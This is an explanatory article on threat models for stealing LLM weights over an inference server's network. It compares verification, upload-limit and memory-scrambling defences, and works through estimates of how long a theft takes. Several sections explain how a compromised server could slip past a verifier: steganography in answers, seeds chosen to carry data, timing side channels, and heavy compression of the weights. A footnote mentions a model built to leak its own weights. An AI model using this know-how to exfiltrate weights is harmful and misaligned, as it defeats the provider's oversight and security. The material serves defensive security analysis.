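# Stealing neural network weights from an inference server: the threat model that excludes physical theft

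## What does it mean to leave physical theft out of a weight-theft threat model?

Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a trained AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Companies that offer a model to the public keep its weights on inference servers, which hold them in memory and compute the model's answers. Some analyses of weight theft assume that the thief controls the server's software but cannot carry off the hardware, so anything stolen must leave over the network. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption most clearly. Exfiltration is the security term for copying data, without permission, out of the place where its owner keeps it.

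### Weights and the servers that hold them

A large language model (LLM) produces text by doing arithmetic on billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights over a vast amount of example text until the model predicts text well, and the final weights are stored in a file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on that file because it holds the results of almost everything expensive about a model: computing power, training data and improvements to the training method. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model is much cheaper. RAND estimated that it costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the money that trained GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

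To use stolen weights, a thief also needs computing power and the architecture, which is the layout of the network the weights fit into. RAND thought a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that a competitor with a stolen copy can run the model, train it further or sell access to it at almost no extra cost. A criminal group or foreign government also escapes the provider's restrictions and monitoring, because those run on the provider's own servers. Nobody can recall a stolen copy. By 2024 RAND had counted one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time. The motive for theft grows because each generation of models costs more to train than the last, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) adds that governments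 increasingly treat advanced models as strategic assets.

Jain and colleagues describe how a server, at start-up, copies the weights from its ordinary memory into the fast memory of its accelerators, the specialised processors (usually graphics processors, or GPUs) that do the arithmetic. The weights stay there unchanged for as long as the service runs. The processors read them on every pass through the model, so one deployment may answer millions of requests with the same weights. During training, the weights change constantly and are held on a few closely managed clusters. For inference, providers copy the finished model onto many machines, often in other companies' buildings. An attacker who gets a partial look at one of these servers can come back later and find the same data in place.

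A provider cannot simply lock the weights in a room with no network connection, because customers expect to reach the model online. They usually do so through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that the resulting traffic in and out of a provider's data centres is often hundreds of gigabytes a day. The provider cannot block the outgoing traffic without cutting customers off from the model.

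With physical theft excluded, the threat model focuses on theft through the server's outgoing traffic. A thief who controls the server can hide fragments of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, a practice known as steganography, while an accomplice posing as a customer collects them. The proposed defence is inference verification, in which a trusted machine recomputes a random sample of the answers and flags any that the model, run correctly, would be unlikely to produce.

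### What a threat model contains

Whether such a defence works depends on what the attacker can do, which security engineers write down in a threat model. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for people who write internet standards, defines a threat model as a description of the capabilities an attacker is assumed to have against some resource. A threat model serves to identify the threats that matter and to "rule some threats explicitly out of scope". The guide's reason for excluding some threats is that nearly every system will fall to an attacker with enough dedication and resources. An analysis that excluded no threats could therefore almost never conclude that a system is secure.

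In practice a threat model has five parts: the asset, the attacker, the attacker's abilities, the components that the defender trusts, and the exclusions. For a web browser, the asset is what the browser stores about its user, such as passwords and login cookies. The attacker runs a malicious website and can send the browser any page. The browser's makers trust the operating system and the person at the keyboard. The developers behind Google's Chrome state their exclusion in Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ*. They offer no defence against someone who has logged into the computer as its owner, or who can run software with the owner's privileges, because such a person can rewrite the browser's own program files and no application can protect itself from that. For lost or stolen laptops, they tell users to turn on full disk encryption, a feature of the operating system, because they have concluded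 that a browser is the wrong place to deal with laptop theft.

Rescorla and Korver describe the usual threat model for internet protocols, which trusts the computers at both ends of a conversation and gives the attacker nearly complete control of the network between them. They call protection against a compromised end "extraordinarily difficult", though a good design can still limit the damage. Rinberg and colleagues address this difficult case. They assume the attacker fully controls the inference server, and they try to limit how fast the weights can leak through its answers. They exclude physical theft because that limit would be useless against an attacker who could also steal the machine.

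### The wording of the exclusion

Rinberg and colleagues call their setting "idealized". They do not attempt to defend against adversaries with "unrestricted physical access to hardware", such as someone who steals servers or storage devices to extract the weights. They focus on places where software, networking and operational controls enforce security. Operational controls are an organisation's rules and routines about who holds which credentials, who reviews a change and who may restore a backup.

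Slightly earlier, the paper makes the same exclusion in different terms, by assuming that the adversary has no access to side channels. Most security engineers use that phrase for unintended signals that carry information, such as the timing of a computation or the power it draws. Here it covers timing attacks, but also uploading the weights through a developer's laptop and physically stealing the device that holds the model. A reader who saw only the words "no side channels" would probably not realize that they also exclude physical theft.

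### Theft, tampering and insiders

"Physical access" can mean at least three things, and the exclusion fits them unequally well.

Physical theft is the removal of a server or storage device that holds the weights. RAND describes a break-in at a Chicago data centre, the fourth there in two years, in which the attackers incapacitated a guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of server equipment. They may well have wanted only the hardware. This kind of theft is easy to notice because a missing server stops answering requests and leaves a gap in the rack.

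In physical tampering, the attacker leaves the hardware in place and attaches something to it, alters it or measures it. Jain and colleagues give the example of a device that records data on the link between a server's main processor and its GPUs. RAND's examples include attackers who posed as overnight janitors at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank and installed keystroke recorders as part of an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Because nothing goes missing and the machine keeps working, the defender may have no reason to look for tampering.

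A physical insider, such as a technician, guard or cleaner, has permission to be in the building and can copy data onto a portable drive without breaking in. The weights of the largest models run to terabytes, and a single portable drive can hold several terabytes.

These categories overlap. RAND files break-ins, planted devices and attacks on protective hardware under unauthorised physical access, and puts bribed or coerced employees in a separate category, human intelligence. Yet its discussion of direct physical access also covers maintenance and cleaning staff whom the organisation has let in. A bribed technician who installs a recording device is both an insider and a tamperer. The distinction is still worth keeping because the defences differ. Locks and guards stop a burglar but do little about a technician with a valid badge. To defend against the technician, an organisation needs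 vetting, supervision and machines that refuse unknown drives.

Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude theft. Whether they also exclude tampering is less clear, because it depends on what counts as "unrestricted" access. An attacker with unlimited time alone with an open machine is out of scope. A contractor who spends fifteen minutes at one rack, under a camera, has restricted access, and the scope statement leaves unclear whether the threat model covers that person. A separate assumption rules out power analysis, which is one kind of measurement, but does not cover a device on an internal link.

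The evidence is mixed on whether leaving out physical theft also leaves out theft by insiders. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the API server is the only interface between the inference server and the outside world. Taken literally, this means that the inference server has no USB port, which excludes a technician who copies the weights to a portable drive. But they also count operational controls among the things that enforce security in their setting, and among their complementary defences they tell providers to block ad-hoc copies to personal storage and to give developers the minimum necessary access. They include an "internal adversary" with access to the inference server, who could be a member of staff, but this adversary can only alter the messages the server sends out.

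The threat model probably assumes that the provider has already stopped insiders from copying the weights by other means. Its limits on the rate of leakage then apply only to traffic through the API, not to weights that someone carries out on a drive.

Brown and colleagues are more explicit on this point. Their attacker has already broken into the server and reached unencrypted weights, but "is not a physical insider" and so cannot load them onto a USB drive. They also set aside hardware security measures. They never mention theft of the server itself, but they rule it out by requiring that the weights leave over the server's network. In both papers, the thief can use only the network. Anyone applying either paper to a real data centre would have to check theft, tampering and insiders separately, since neither explicitly addresses all three.

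### Who takes on the excluded risk

Exclusions like these are routine, and formal standards contain them too. Under the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of computer products, a protection profile lists what every product of a given type must do to pass. The current profile for network devices, such as routers and switches, describes the device as "assumed to be physically protected in its operational environment" (ND iTC, 2025). The profile therefore has no requirements for tamper protection, and a router can pass even if anyone who opens the case can read its data. For a virtual device, which exists only as software on a shared machine, the assumption applies to that machine.

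ND iTC then assigns responsibility for the protection. The environment, in effect whoever runs the site, must provide physical security "commensurate with the value" of the device and its data. A separate assumption is that administrators are trustworthy and that the device need not withstand a malicious one. Under another, an administrator must make sure that nobody can recover keys or passwords from discarded equipment. This list is clearer about responsibility than the single sentence in Rinberg and colleagues' paper, because a buyer of the router can check who is responsible for each item.

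Sometimes nobody is responsible for the physical attacks that a threat model leaves out. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a design for protecting models that run on a user's own device, relies on TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that isolates trusted software from the rest of the system. It excludes physical attacks on the confidentiality of memory, on the grounds that TrustZone does not encrypt memory and that future hardware can deal with the problem. That may well be true, but until such hardware arrives, owners of current devices have no one to pass the risk to.

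For an inference server, the effect of leaving out physical theft depends on who runs the building. A provider with its own data centre can leave the prevention of physical theft to its guards and facilities staff. But many providers rent, and Jain and colleagues stress that these providers control the software but give up physical control of the hardware to a cloud company whose staff and other tenants they cannot audit. Jain and colleagues therefore make the opposite choice to Rinberg and colleagues. They trust the serving software and distrust the hardware around it, as well as anyone in a position to attach a recording device. They exclude an attacker who has taken over the server's operating system, which is roughly the attacker that Rinberg and colleagues assume. A provider that faces both kinds of attacker cannot rely on either threat model alone.

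These exclusions are not evidence that the excluded attacks are rare. RAND cites a count of more than 20,000 publicly reported data breaches in the United States, almost 12 percent of which involved a physical element. The count covers all kinds of data breaches and may define "physical" more loosely than RAND does, so it doesn't measure how often weights are stolen, but it makes it hard to dismiss physical access as far-fetched. RAND also warns that encryption alone will not stop an intruder who reaches the machine, because the intruder can plant something that waits for a legitimate user to unlock the data.

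Rinberg and colleagues aim their scheme at the upper end of RAND's five-level scale of weight security, where the attackers include the most capable states, which can send people as well as malware. If physical security has to match the value of what it protects, as ND iTC requires for a router, then a file that cost a hundred million dollars to produce needs strong physical security.

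## What can the attacker do, and what must the defender be able to trust?

Rinberg and colleagues propose a design with three machines. The attacker controls the inference server completely. The API server passes requests in and answers out, and logs both. The verification server rechecks a sample of the logged answers and is separate from the other two. The attacker's accomplice is a customer outside the data centre.

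This design assumes that the attacker has certain powers and that the defender can rely on certain things. Mistakes about the attacker's powers are usually harmless, because a real attacker who is weaker than the assumed one will leak less than the calculations allow. Mistakes about what the defender can trust are worse, because the calculations may not apply at all if the attacker can reach something the defender relies on.

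### Why the verifier needs the seed

A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler then picks one using random numbers. Computers generate these numbers by formula from a starting value called the seed. The same seed, prompt and settings should therefore give the same answer every time, and in practice they almost do. GPUs add numbers in different orders depending on how busy they are, which changes the rounding and occasionally changes which token is picked.

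Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found that more than 98 percent of tokens match exactly when the verifier uses the provider's seed. Where a token differs, there are usually only two or three plausible alternatives. The attacker can therefore hide data only at the few points where rounding leaves a choice. Without the seed, the verifier could only check whether the model might have written the text, and a huge number of texts would pass.

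Checking the model's internal calculations would not replace checking its seed. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could write any text, run the model over it and report the genuine calculations.

### What the attacker controls

Rinberg and colleagues assume that an attacker inside the data centre can rewrite every message that leaves the inference server. The defender can't rely on monitoring software on that server, because the attacker can switch it off or feed it false readings. An accomplice outside can send any prompt, as often as they like, and can set the seed and the sampling options, including the temperature, which controls how often the sampler picks less likely tokens. The two can also agree on a code in advance and share a secret key of any length.

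The compromised server and the accomplice can also both compute the model's token probabilities for the prompts they use. Rinberg and colleagues give two ways the accomplice could do this without having the weights it is trying to steal. It may already have stolen a small model that the provider offers through the same API, in which case the server could hide a larger model's weights in the small model's answers. Or it may have used distillation, which means training an imitation on a model's outputs. The imitation would only have to work on a narrow set of prompts, because the thieves could restrict themselves to those.

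### What the defender has to trust

The verification server must run its code correctly, since an attacker who controlled it could approve every answer. Someone able to take over the inference server could take over the verification server too, which Rinberg and colleagues call one of the core challenges of their proposal. Their suggestions depend on verification being less demanding than inference. No customer is waiting for the result, so the verification server can run simple, slow code that seldom changes and that engineers can watch closely. It could run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that shields a program from the rest of the machine. Several teams could each run a verification server on separate systems. A provider that cannot afford a separate system could go back to a copy of its software from before the break-in, although it would need to know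 when the break-in happened.

The verification server needs its own copy of the weights to recompute answers, so an attacker could steal them from there too. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the server doesn't leak the weights, and suggest limiting its outgoing traffic to little more than its verdicts. A verdict of "pass" or "flag" carries at most one bit, so an attacker who controlled the server and could send a million verdicts a day would need about 22,000 years to extract a terabyte. Limiting traffic doesn't prevent physical theft, and the verification server gives a thief another machine to steal the weights from.

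The log has to record what customers received. An attacker can use any answers that leave the server unlogged to smuggle out weights. If the log shows the model's original answer but the customer gets an altered one, the verifier will recompute the original and find nothing wrong. The attacker might also edit the log afterwards, so Rinberg and colleagues propose protecting it with cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change whenever the data changes. A Merkle tree combines the fingerprints of all the records into one, so that nobody can alter an old record without changing the combined fingerprint. Other systems would keep copies of past fingerprints, and an attacker would have to break into all of them to hide a change.

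A fingerprint shows only that a record has not changed since it was written, so a record that was false from the start will still match its fingerprint. The component that writes the log must therefore have access to the real outgoing message and be beyond the attacker's control. In this design, that component is the API server, so the defender has to trust it. Rinberg and colleagues also describe the inference server checking data against the logged fingerprints when it loads the data, but an attacker who controls that server can skip the check.

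The attacker must not know or be able to influence which answers the verifier will check. If one answer in a hundred contains hidden data, a random check of 460 answers has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the verifier needs 100 such answers to be sure that something is wrong, it has to check 12,460 for the same chance of success. But an attacker who knew the selection in advance would hide data only in the other answers, where the checks would never find it. Rinberg and colleagues compare the scheme to the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates cannot tell when the guard is watching, but note that the comparison works only if the prisoners cannot all escape at once. The weights meet this condition because they are far too large to fit in one answer.

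Every message that leaves the inference server must answer a message that came in. Otherwise, the server could send data to anyone at any time. This rule limits the speed of the theft to the rate at which the accomplices send requests, and a provider can slow them down by checking customers' identities and limiting how much each one may request.

The last assumption, that there are no side channels, is strong even if we consider only timing. *Whisper Leak* (2025) explains that many services stream an answer to the customer piece by piece, and that the model's internal processing affects the timing and size of the pieces. A compromised server could lengthen some of the pauses between pieces to encode stolen data. The verifier would still pass the answer, because every word would be correct. Rinberg and colleagues recommend sending replies at a steady pace and padding them to standard lengths.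 This can work against their attacker only if a machine other than the inference server controls the pacing.

Rinberg and colleagues also say, though only in a footnote, that their scheme offers no defence against a model designed to reveal its own weights. The verifier checks that an answer came from the correct computation, but not that the computation is harmless. With such a model, the verifier would get the same output and let it through.

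A cap on the total data leaving the data centre needs far less trust. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, suggested that because weights are such large files, a low enough cap might stop an attacker who had totally compromised the inference servers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. This holds even if the verifier, the log and the random sampling all fail. The equipment that enforces the cap must still be out of the attacker's reach, and it measures only network traffic.

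### The security game

Rinberg and colleagues turn their threat model into a game, which is how cryptographers usually make a claim about security precise. The attacker plays both the sender inside the data centre and the receiver outside. A "warden", who stands for the verifier, reads the message between them. The game is about one answer to one prompt, and goes as follows:

1. The attacker prepares. An algorithm *A*₀ writes notes for the sender and notes for the receiver, before anyone knows the secret or the seed.
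2. A referee draws a secret *X* of *n* random bits, which stands for the weights, and a seed *σ* of *λ* random bits.
3. The sender, *A*₁, takes its notes, the secret and the seed, and writes an answer *T* of at most *ℓ* tokens.
4. The warden, *W*, examines the seed and the answer. If *W*(*σ*, *T*) = 1, the warden has flagged the answer and the attacker loses.
5. The receiver, *A*₂, takes its notes, the answer and, in the standard version, the seed, and tries to reconstruct the secret. The attacker wins if the reconstruction equals *X* exactly.

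Random bits are a fair substitute for the weights as long as nobody can compress the weights further, because a random string has no pattern for the receiver to exploit. If the thief can compress the weights, *n* should be their compressed size.

Two numbers describe how good a warden is. The false-positive rate, *α*, is the highest chance, over all seeds, that the warden flags an honest answer. The attacker's advantage, *ε*, is how much better the attacker can do than by guessing blindly, which succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. A warden is (*α*, *ε*)-exfiltration secure if, for every seed *σ*,

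Pr[*W*(*σ*, *T*) = 1] ≤ *α* when *T* is an honest answer,

and if, for every attacker,

Pr[the attacker wins] − 2⁻ⁿ ≤ *ε*.

Both conditions are necessary because a warden could stop every theft by flagging everything, which would leave customers without answers, or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing, which would let every theft through.

For example, suppose the secret has 10 bits, and so 1,024 possible values, and the warden would accept only four different answers for the seed being used. By choosing among the four, the sender can tell the receiver which quarter of the possible values contains the secret. The receiver then guesses among 256 values and wins with probability 1/256 instead of 1/1,024. The advantage is the difference between these probabilities, about 0.003.

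A small *ε* can be misleading, though, because the receiver has to get every bit right to win. A receiver who learned all but 20 bits of a terabyte file would win only about one game in a million, despite having stolen practically the whole model. The number of answers the warden would accept is more useful to a provider than *ε*, because it limits how many bits each answer can carry.

The game assumes that the warden sees the true seed and the true answer, which in a data centre requires a trustworthy log and verifier. The warden also reads every answer, whereas a real verifier reads only a sample, so that sample must be random and secret. The receiver gets only the answer *T* and the notes, plus the seed in the standard version, so the game excludes side channels and physical theft. Stealing the server would in effect give *X* directly to the receiver, and the attacker would win however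 good the warden was.

### Knowing the seed and choosing it

Rinberg and colleagues seem to contradict themselves about inference seeds. In their baseline threat model, outside attackers can choose the seed, but their appendix on trust says that the adversary "cannot specify or influence the inference seed". Their most general result, Theorem 5.1, allows both the sender and the receiver to know the seed. Most of the conflict goes away if we distinguish knowing a seed from choosing it and consider who chooses it.

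Theorem 5.1 holds even if the seed is public. It depends on the number of answers that the warden would accept for a given seed. A sender and receiver who know the seed can both list these answers, and the sender can signal by picking one, but knowing the seed does not add answers to the list.

If the accomplice outside chooses the seed, the choice cannot convey anything about the weights, because the accomplice does not have them. But the accomplice can still look for a combination of prompt and seed that gives an unusually long list. Theorem 5.1 also holds in this case, because its upper limit on the length of the list applies to every seed. Leak rates measured on ordinary prompts may no longer hold, and Rinberg and colleagues say it is still an open question how much a determined attacker could gain from well-chosen prompts.

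If the attacker on the inference server chooses the seed, they can use it to carry a piece of the weights, which they can read. *Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle, Sander et al., 2026) showed that a receiver can recover a 32-bit seed from the text of an ordinary answer. The server computes the answer honestly from the chosen seed, so a verifier using the same seed finds no mismatch. An accurate log does not help, because the seed it records is the one the attacker picked. Theorem 5.1 does not protect against this, because the referee in its game draws the seed independently of the secret. An attacker who could restart a request until a convenient seed came up would have much the same advantage, so the appendix also requires a limit on retries that auditors can check.

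Theorem 5.1 requires a seed that the inference server cannot influence. The seed need not be secret, and it may even come from the accomplice. The condition in the appendix is stricter than the theorem requires, because it bars every adversary, including outside adversaries, from influencing the seed.

The two tighter results, Theorems 5.2 and 5.3, do require the seed to be secret, because they apply to a version of the game in which the receiver never gets it. Neither theorem covers a service that lets customers set their own seeds, since an accomplice who chose the seed would know it. Both also require the seed to have more bits than the answer can hold, so that the sender cannot pass on the whole seed. A long seed helps only if a trusted machine draws it, because an inference server that chose the seed could fit more stolen data into a longer one.

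Theorem 5.2 adds the most demanding condition, that the inference server must get the random numbers for each token from a trusted system, and only after committing to the previous token. Theorem 5.3 doesn't require this exchange. It instead assumes that the random numbers for each token depend on the tokens already written, and that the sender has time to try only a limited number of continuations. A provider could enforce that limit by requiring a minimum speed. Both theorems also make the simplifying assumption that choices between tokens arise independently and at a fixed rate. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find prompts that break this pattern.

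The simplest course for a provider is to follow their advice and not let users set seeds. Their suggestions also allow a compromise, in which a trusted machine combines the customer's number with a secret key and uses the result as the real seed. A customer who repeated a request would still get nearly the same answer, but could not choose or predict the random numbers behind it. Temperature and the other sampling options raise a similar conflict, because the baseline threat model lets the outside attacker choose them, while the appendix calls for settings that stay fixed within each session. The provider has to decide how much control over these options its customers need.

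### A thief who needs time

Brown and colleagues also assume a compromised server and an attacker who holds customer accounts, but they focus on how long the theft takes. Their attacker is an advanced persistent threat, a skilled intruder who stays hidden in a network for a long time. They don't consider how the intruder broke in. The intruder wants the weights themselves, not an imitation made by distillation, and can take them only over the network.

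The defender has simpler tools than in Rinberg and colleagues' design. The defender limits the network's capacity to what customers are expected to need, and uses deep packet inspection to check that the contents of outgoing traffic have the expected format. The attacker therefore has to hide the weights in normal-looking answers, and collects those answers through fake accounts. Because nobody recomputes the answers, the defender does not have to protect a verifier, a log or a source of seeds, but also cannot detect an answer that has the right format and the wrong words. The threat model also covers images, audio and video, in which the attacker can hide much more data than in text.

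Brown and colleagues give the defender a fixed chance of noticing the attacker each day, so a theft that takes longer is more likely to be noticed. They admit this is a simplification, since a busier attacker would probably be easier to catch. They also leave out the computation needed to compress the weights on the compromised server, which the defender might notice.

Brown and colleagues also assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it, and they count a theft as failed if the defender detects it at any point before the last piece has left. This is reasonable if the thief sends the file from beginning to end, since a model with half its layers missing is of little use. It is less convincing if the thief chooses what to send, because their own compression experiments show that a small fraction of the original bits can preserve most of a model's ability. The thief may therefore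 need to send much less data than the file on the server contains.

Brown and colleagues leave hardware security measures out of their threat model but recommend them in an appendix as an extra layer of defence. One example is secure boot, which lets a processor run only software that its maker or owner has authorised.

### Trusting the software and not the hardware

Jain and colleagues consider attackers who have a recording device, control another machine in the data centre, or control a GPU on the same high-speed network. Their defence, CloakLM, scrambles the layout of weights in GPU memory. It relies on the server's own software, including the GPU drivers and the hypervisor, which divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. When a provider rents a virtual machine, the cloud company usually runs the hypervisor, so the provider must trust that company with more than physical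 security.

They concede that someone with unrestricted physical control of a device can always recover some data, and they count their defence as successful if piecing the model together from captured data would cost more than training an equivalent one. This criterion makes their results hard to compare with those of the other two, because Rinberg and colleagues measure success in bits and Brown and colleagues measure it in days.

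| | Rinberg and colleagues | Brown and colleagues | Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker's position** | Controls the inference server; an accomplice sends the queries | Controls the inference server and many fake customer accounts | Outside the serving software, with access to internal links, nearby machines or GPUs on the same network |
| **What the defender trusts** | Verification server, log, secret random sampling, pairing of outputs with inputs, source of the seeds | Traffic inspection and the limit on network capacity | Operating system, hypervisor, GPU drivers and serving software |
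| **What the threat model excludes** | Unrestricted physical access, side channels, models designed to reveal their weights | Physical insiders, hardware security measures, the original break-in, distillation | Takeover of the host, timing and power side channels, data left behind in shared memory |
| **Removal of the server** | Explicitly out of scope | No mention, but the weights must leave over the network | No mention; the focus is on hardware that stays in place and running |
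| **What counts as success** | Few hidden bits per answer, with few false alarms | A theft slow enough for the defender to notice | Reconstruction that costs more than training a new model |

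## How long does it take to steal the weights over the network?

When physical theft is excluded, the size of the weights helps the defender. A thief can send a password file or a batch of emails over the network in seconds, but the weights of a large model can fill terabytes, as Karvonen (2024) notes in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*. If the thief can send only a little data at a time, the theft may take months.

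### The formula

Brown and colleagues estimate the number of days that a theft takes, *T*, as

*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

where

- *M* is the size of the model in bits;
- *c* is the fraction of that size left after compression, so a thief who shrinks the file 32-fold has *c* = 1/32, and one who does not compress it has *c* = 1;
- *E* is the number of bits that the service sends to each user per day;
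- *N* is the number of accounts that the thief uses each day;
- *s* is the share of the output that can carry hidden data.

The number of days the theft takes is the amount of data the thief has to move divided by the amount the thief can move in a day.

Their example is a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights, so *M* is 2.88 × 10¹³ bits, or 3.6 terabytes. They suppose that the average user receives ten 500-word pages of text a day. At six characters per word, counting the space, and eight bits per character, *E* is 240,000 bits. They assume 100 million daily users and guess that a thief could run up to 0.2 percent of the accounts, or 200,000, before anyone became suspicious. They base the hidden share on earlier steganography research that hid up to five bits in each word, about a tenth of the bits in an average word.

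The thief can therefore move 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 × 10⁹ bits a day, or 600 megabytes. Without compression, the theft takes

*T* = (2.88 × 10¹³) / (4.8 × 10⁹) = 6,000 days,

which is more than 16 years. If the thief compresses the file to 1/32 of its size, only about 112 gigabytes have to leave, and the theft takes about 188 days.

If the defender has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the thief each day, a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. Brown and colleagues set *p* at 0.1 percent, which gives the 6,000-day theft about a 0.2 percent chance of success. Compression alone shortens the theft to 188 days and raises that chance to about 83 percent.

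The cost of the queries would not deter a serious thief. In 188 days the 200,000 accounts would receive about 190 billion words. RAND estimates that producing a thousand tokens costs the provider less than half a cent. At about four tokens for every three words, the text would cost the provider at most $1.25 million. The thief would pay the higher customer price, but GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train.

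Because the inputs multiply, an error in any one changes the answer proportionally. Ten pages per user may be too high. Brown and colleagues cite a February 2024 statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. That is 1,000 words for each of 100 million users, a fifth of the assumed amount, and would lengthen the theft from 188 days to about 940. On the other hand, the thief could request more pages per account than an average user does. At 100 pages a day per account, the theft would take 19 days, although such heavy use might attract attention.

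### Images, voice and video

Brown and colleagues allow 1.5 megabytes for an image, 50 times as much as for the ten pages of text. If the average user also receives one image a day, *E* rises to 12,240,000 bits. Without compression, the theft then takes about 118 days and has about an 89 percent chance of success. With compression, it takes about 3.7 days and the chance rises to about 99.6 percent. Half an hour of speech or video a day shortens the theft much further.

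| What the average user receives each day | Hidden data leaving per day | Time without compression | Time at 1/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 0.6 gigabytes | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 31 gigabytes | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 607 gigabytes | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 23 terabytes | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

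I would not read the bottom rows as forecasts.

Brown and colleagues describe real-time video from a model as a hypothetical future use. The rows for speech and video apply only if the machine holding the language model's weights sends out the finished audio or video. If separate machines produce it, a thief on the language model's server can use only the much smaller flow of text between the machines. Brown and colleagues use a hidden share of one tenth for every medium, although images and sound can probably hide more than text.

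### The same file on a drive

All 3.6 terabytes fit on one storage drive. A thief with physical access could copy the weights in an hour to a portable drive that writes a gigabyte per second, or remove a drive that already holds them without copying anything. The number of accounts, the traffic per user and the hidden share don't affect physical theft, and compression hardly matters because the file fits on the drive without it.

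A network thief runs a small risk of detection every day for months, while someone carrying a drive runs a larger risk once, on the way out of the building. If guards caught nine out of ten people carrying drives, each attempt would still be 40 times as likely to succeed as theft through text without compression, though much less likely than theft through text with compression.

Greenblatt's proposal for upload limits also leaves out physical theft. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt gave about a 25 percent chance that such limits could cheaply stop attackers from extracting the weights unless they got past physical security, for example by entering the data centre and leaving with the weights on a thumb drive.

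Size also gives little protection when the secret weights are small. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), a blog post that accompanies *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, considers an organisation that runs a publicly available model with a private LoRA, a small set of extra weights that adapts the model to a particular job. A thief who used all of a connection that carries a gigabyte a day could steal a 100-megabyte LoRA in 2.4 hours.

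### How far can a thief compress a model?

The 188-day estimate depends on shrinking the file 32-fold, from 16 bits per weight to half a bit. Providers already compress models two- or fourfold to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed model to work well and answer quickly. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it with further training.

Brown and colleagues tested this on two small public models from the Qwen2 family, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. They compressed each model to three sizes, repaired the compressed versions, and ran them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25 percent.

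| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 7.9-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 13.9-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 27.6-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5.3-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7.1-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.52 | 10.5-fold | 48.5 |

The best result came from the smaller model, which lost only 1.6 percentage points at 1.15 bits per weight. The repair training did not supply this ability, because a model that started from random weights scored 25.6 after the same training. Brown and colleagues call this a 16-fold compression, but 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. At that ratio the text-only theft takes 431 days and succeeds about 65 percent of the time.

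MMLU scores may also understate the damage. When Brown and colleagues tested the models on ordinary web text, the typical probability that the smaller model assigned to the correct next token fell by about a third at 1.15 bits. They did not test whether that model could still write a long answer or a working program.

The larger model fared worse, losing 22 points at 1.52 bits per weight and scoring below the uncompressed smaller model, so a thief would have done better to steal the smaller one. But Brown and colleagues repaired the larger model with only 50 million tokens of text, compared with a billion for the smaller one, which may explain its poor results. A thief with enough computing power to run a leading model could probably repair it with more text.

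Brown and colleagues also suggest that Llama-3-70B, Meta's 70-billion-weight model, might compress 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight. If a GPT-4-sized model could shrink that far, stealing it would take 38 days through text alone and less than a day through text and images. They base this suggestion on the compressed weights differing little, on average, from the originals. They lacked the resources to fully test the compressed model's ability.

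There is reason to doubt that such a model would work. Information theory shows that if the weights were independent draws from a bell curve, even the best possible compression to 0.1 bits per weight would leave an average squared error of 2⁻⁰·², or 87 percent, of their variance. Real weights have patterns that compression can exploit, so this limit does not apply to them exactly. However, most of a model's weights are small numbers, so the error can look small even when it is large relative to the weights.

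The same measurements suggest that larger models are easier to compress, which would hurt providers of the largest models. The ability tests neither confirm nor refute this, because the repair was unequal. The worked example assumes 32-fold compression, which is more than any level in those tests, so 188 days is what a thief might achieve, not a demonstrated result.

### The chance of detection

In the formula, the daily chance of detection is the same however active the thief is, so a faster thief is less likely to be caught. If the daily risk were instead proportional to the data stolen that day, a thief who worked twice as fast would run twice the risk for half as many days, and the overall chance of detection would stay about the same. Using more accounts would then no longer improve the thief's odds, but compression still would, because it reduces the total amount of data.

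A 0.1 percent daily chance of detection also favors the thief. It implies that half of all thieves would remain unnoticed for 693 days, nearly two years. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in the cases that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. The median was 122 days for cyber espionage, which is closer to the kind of intrusion that Brown and colleagues have in mind.

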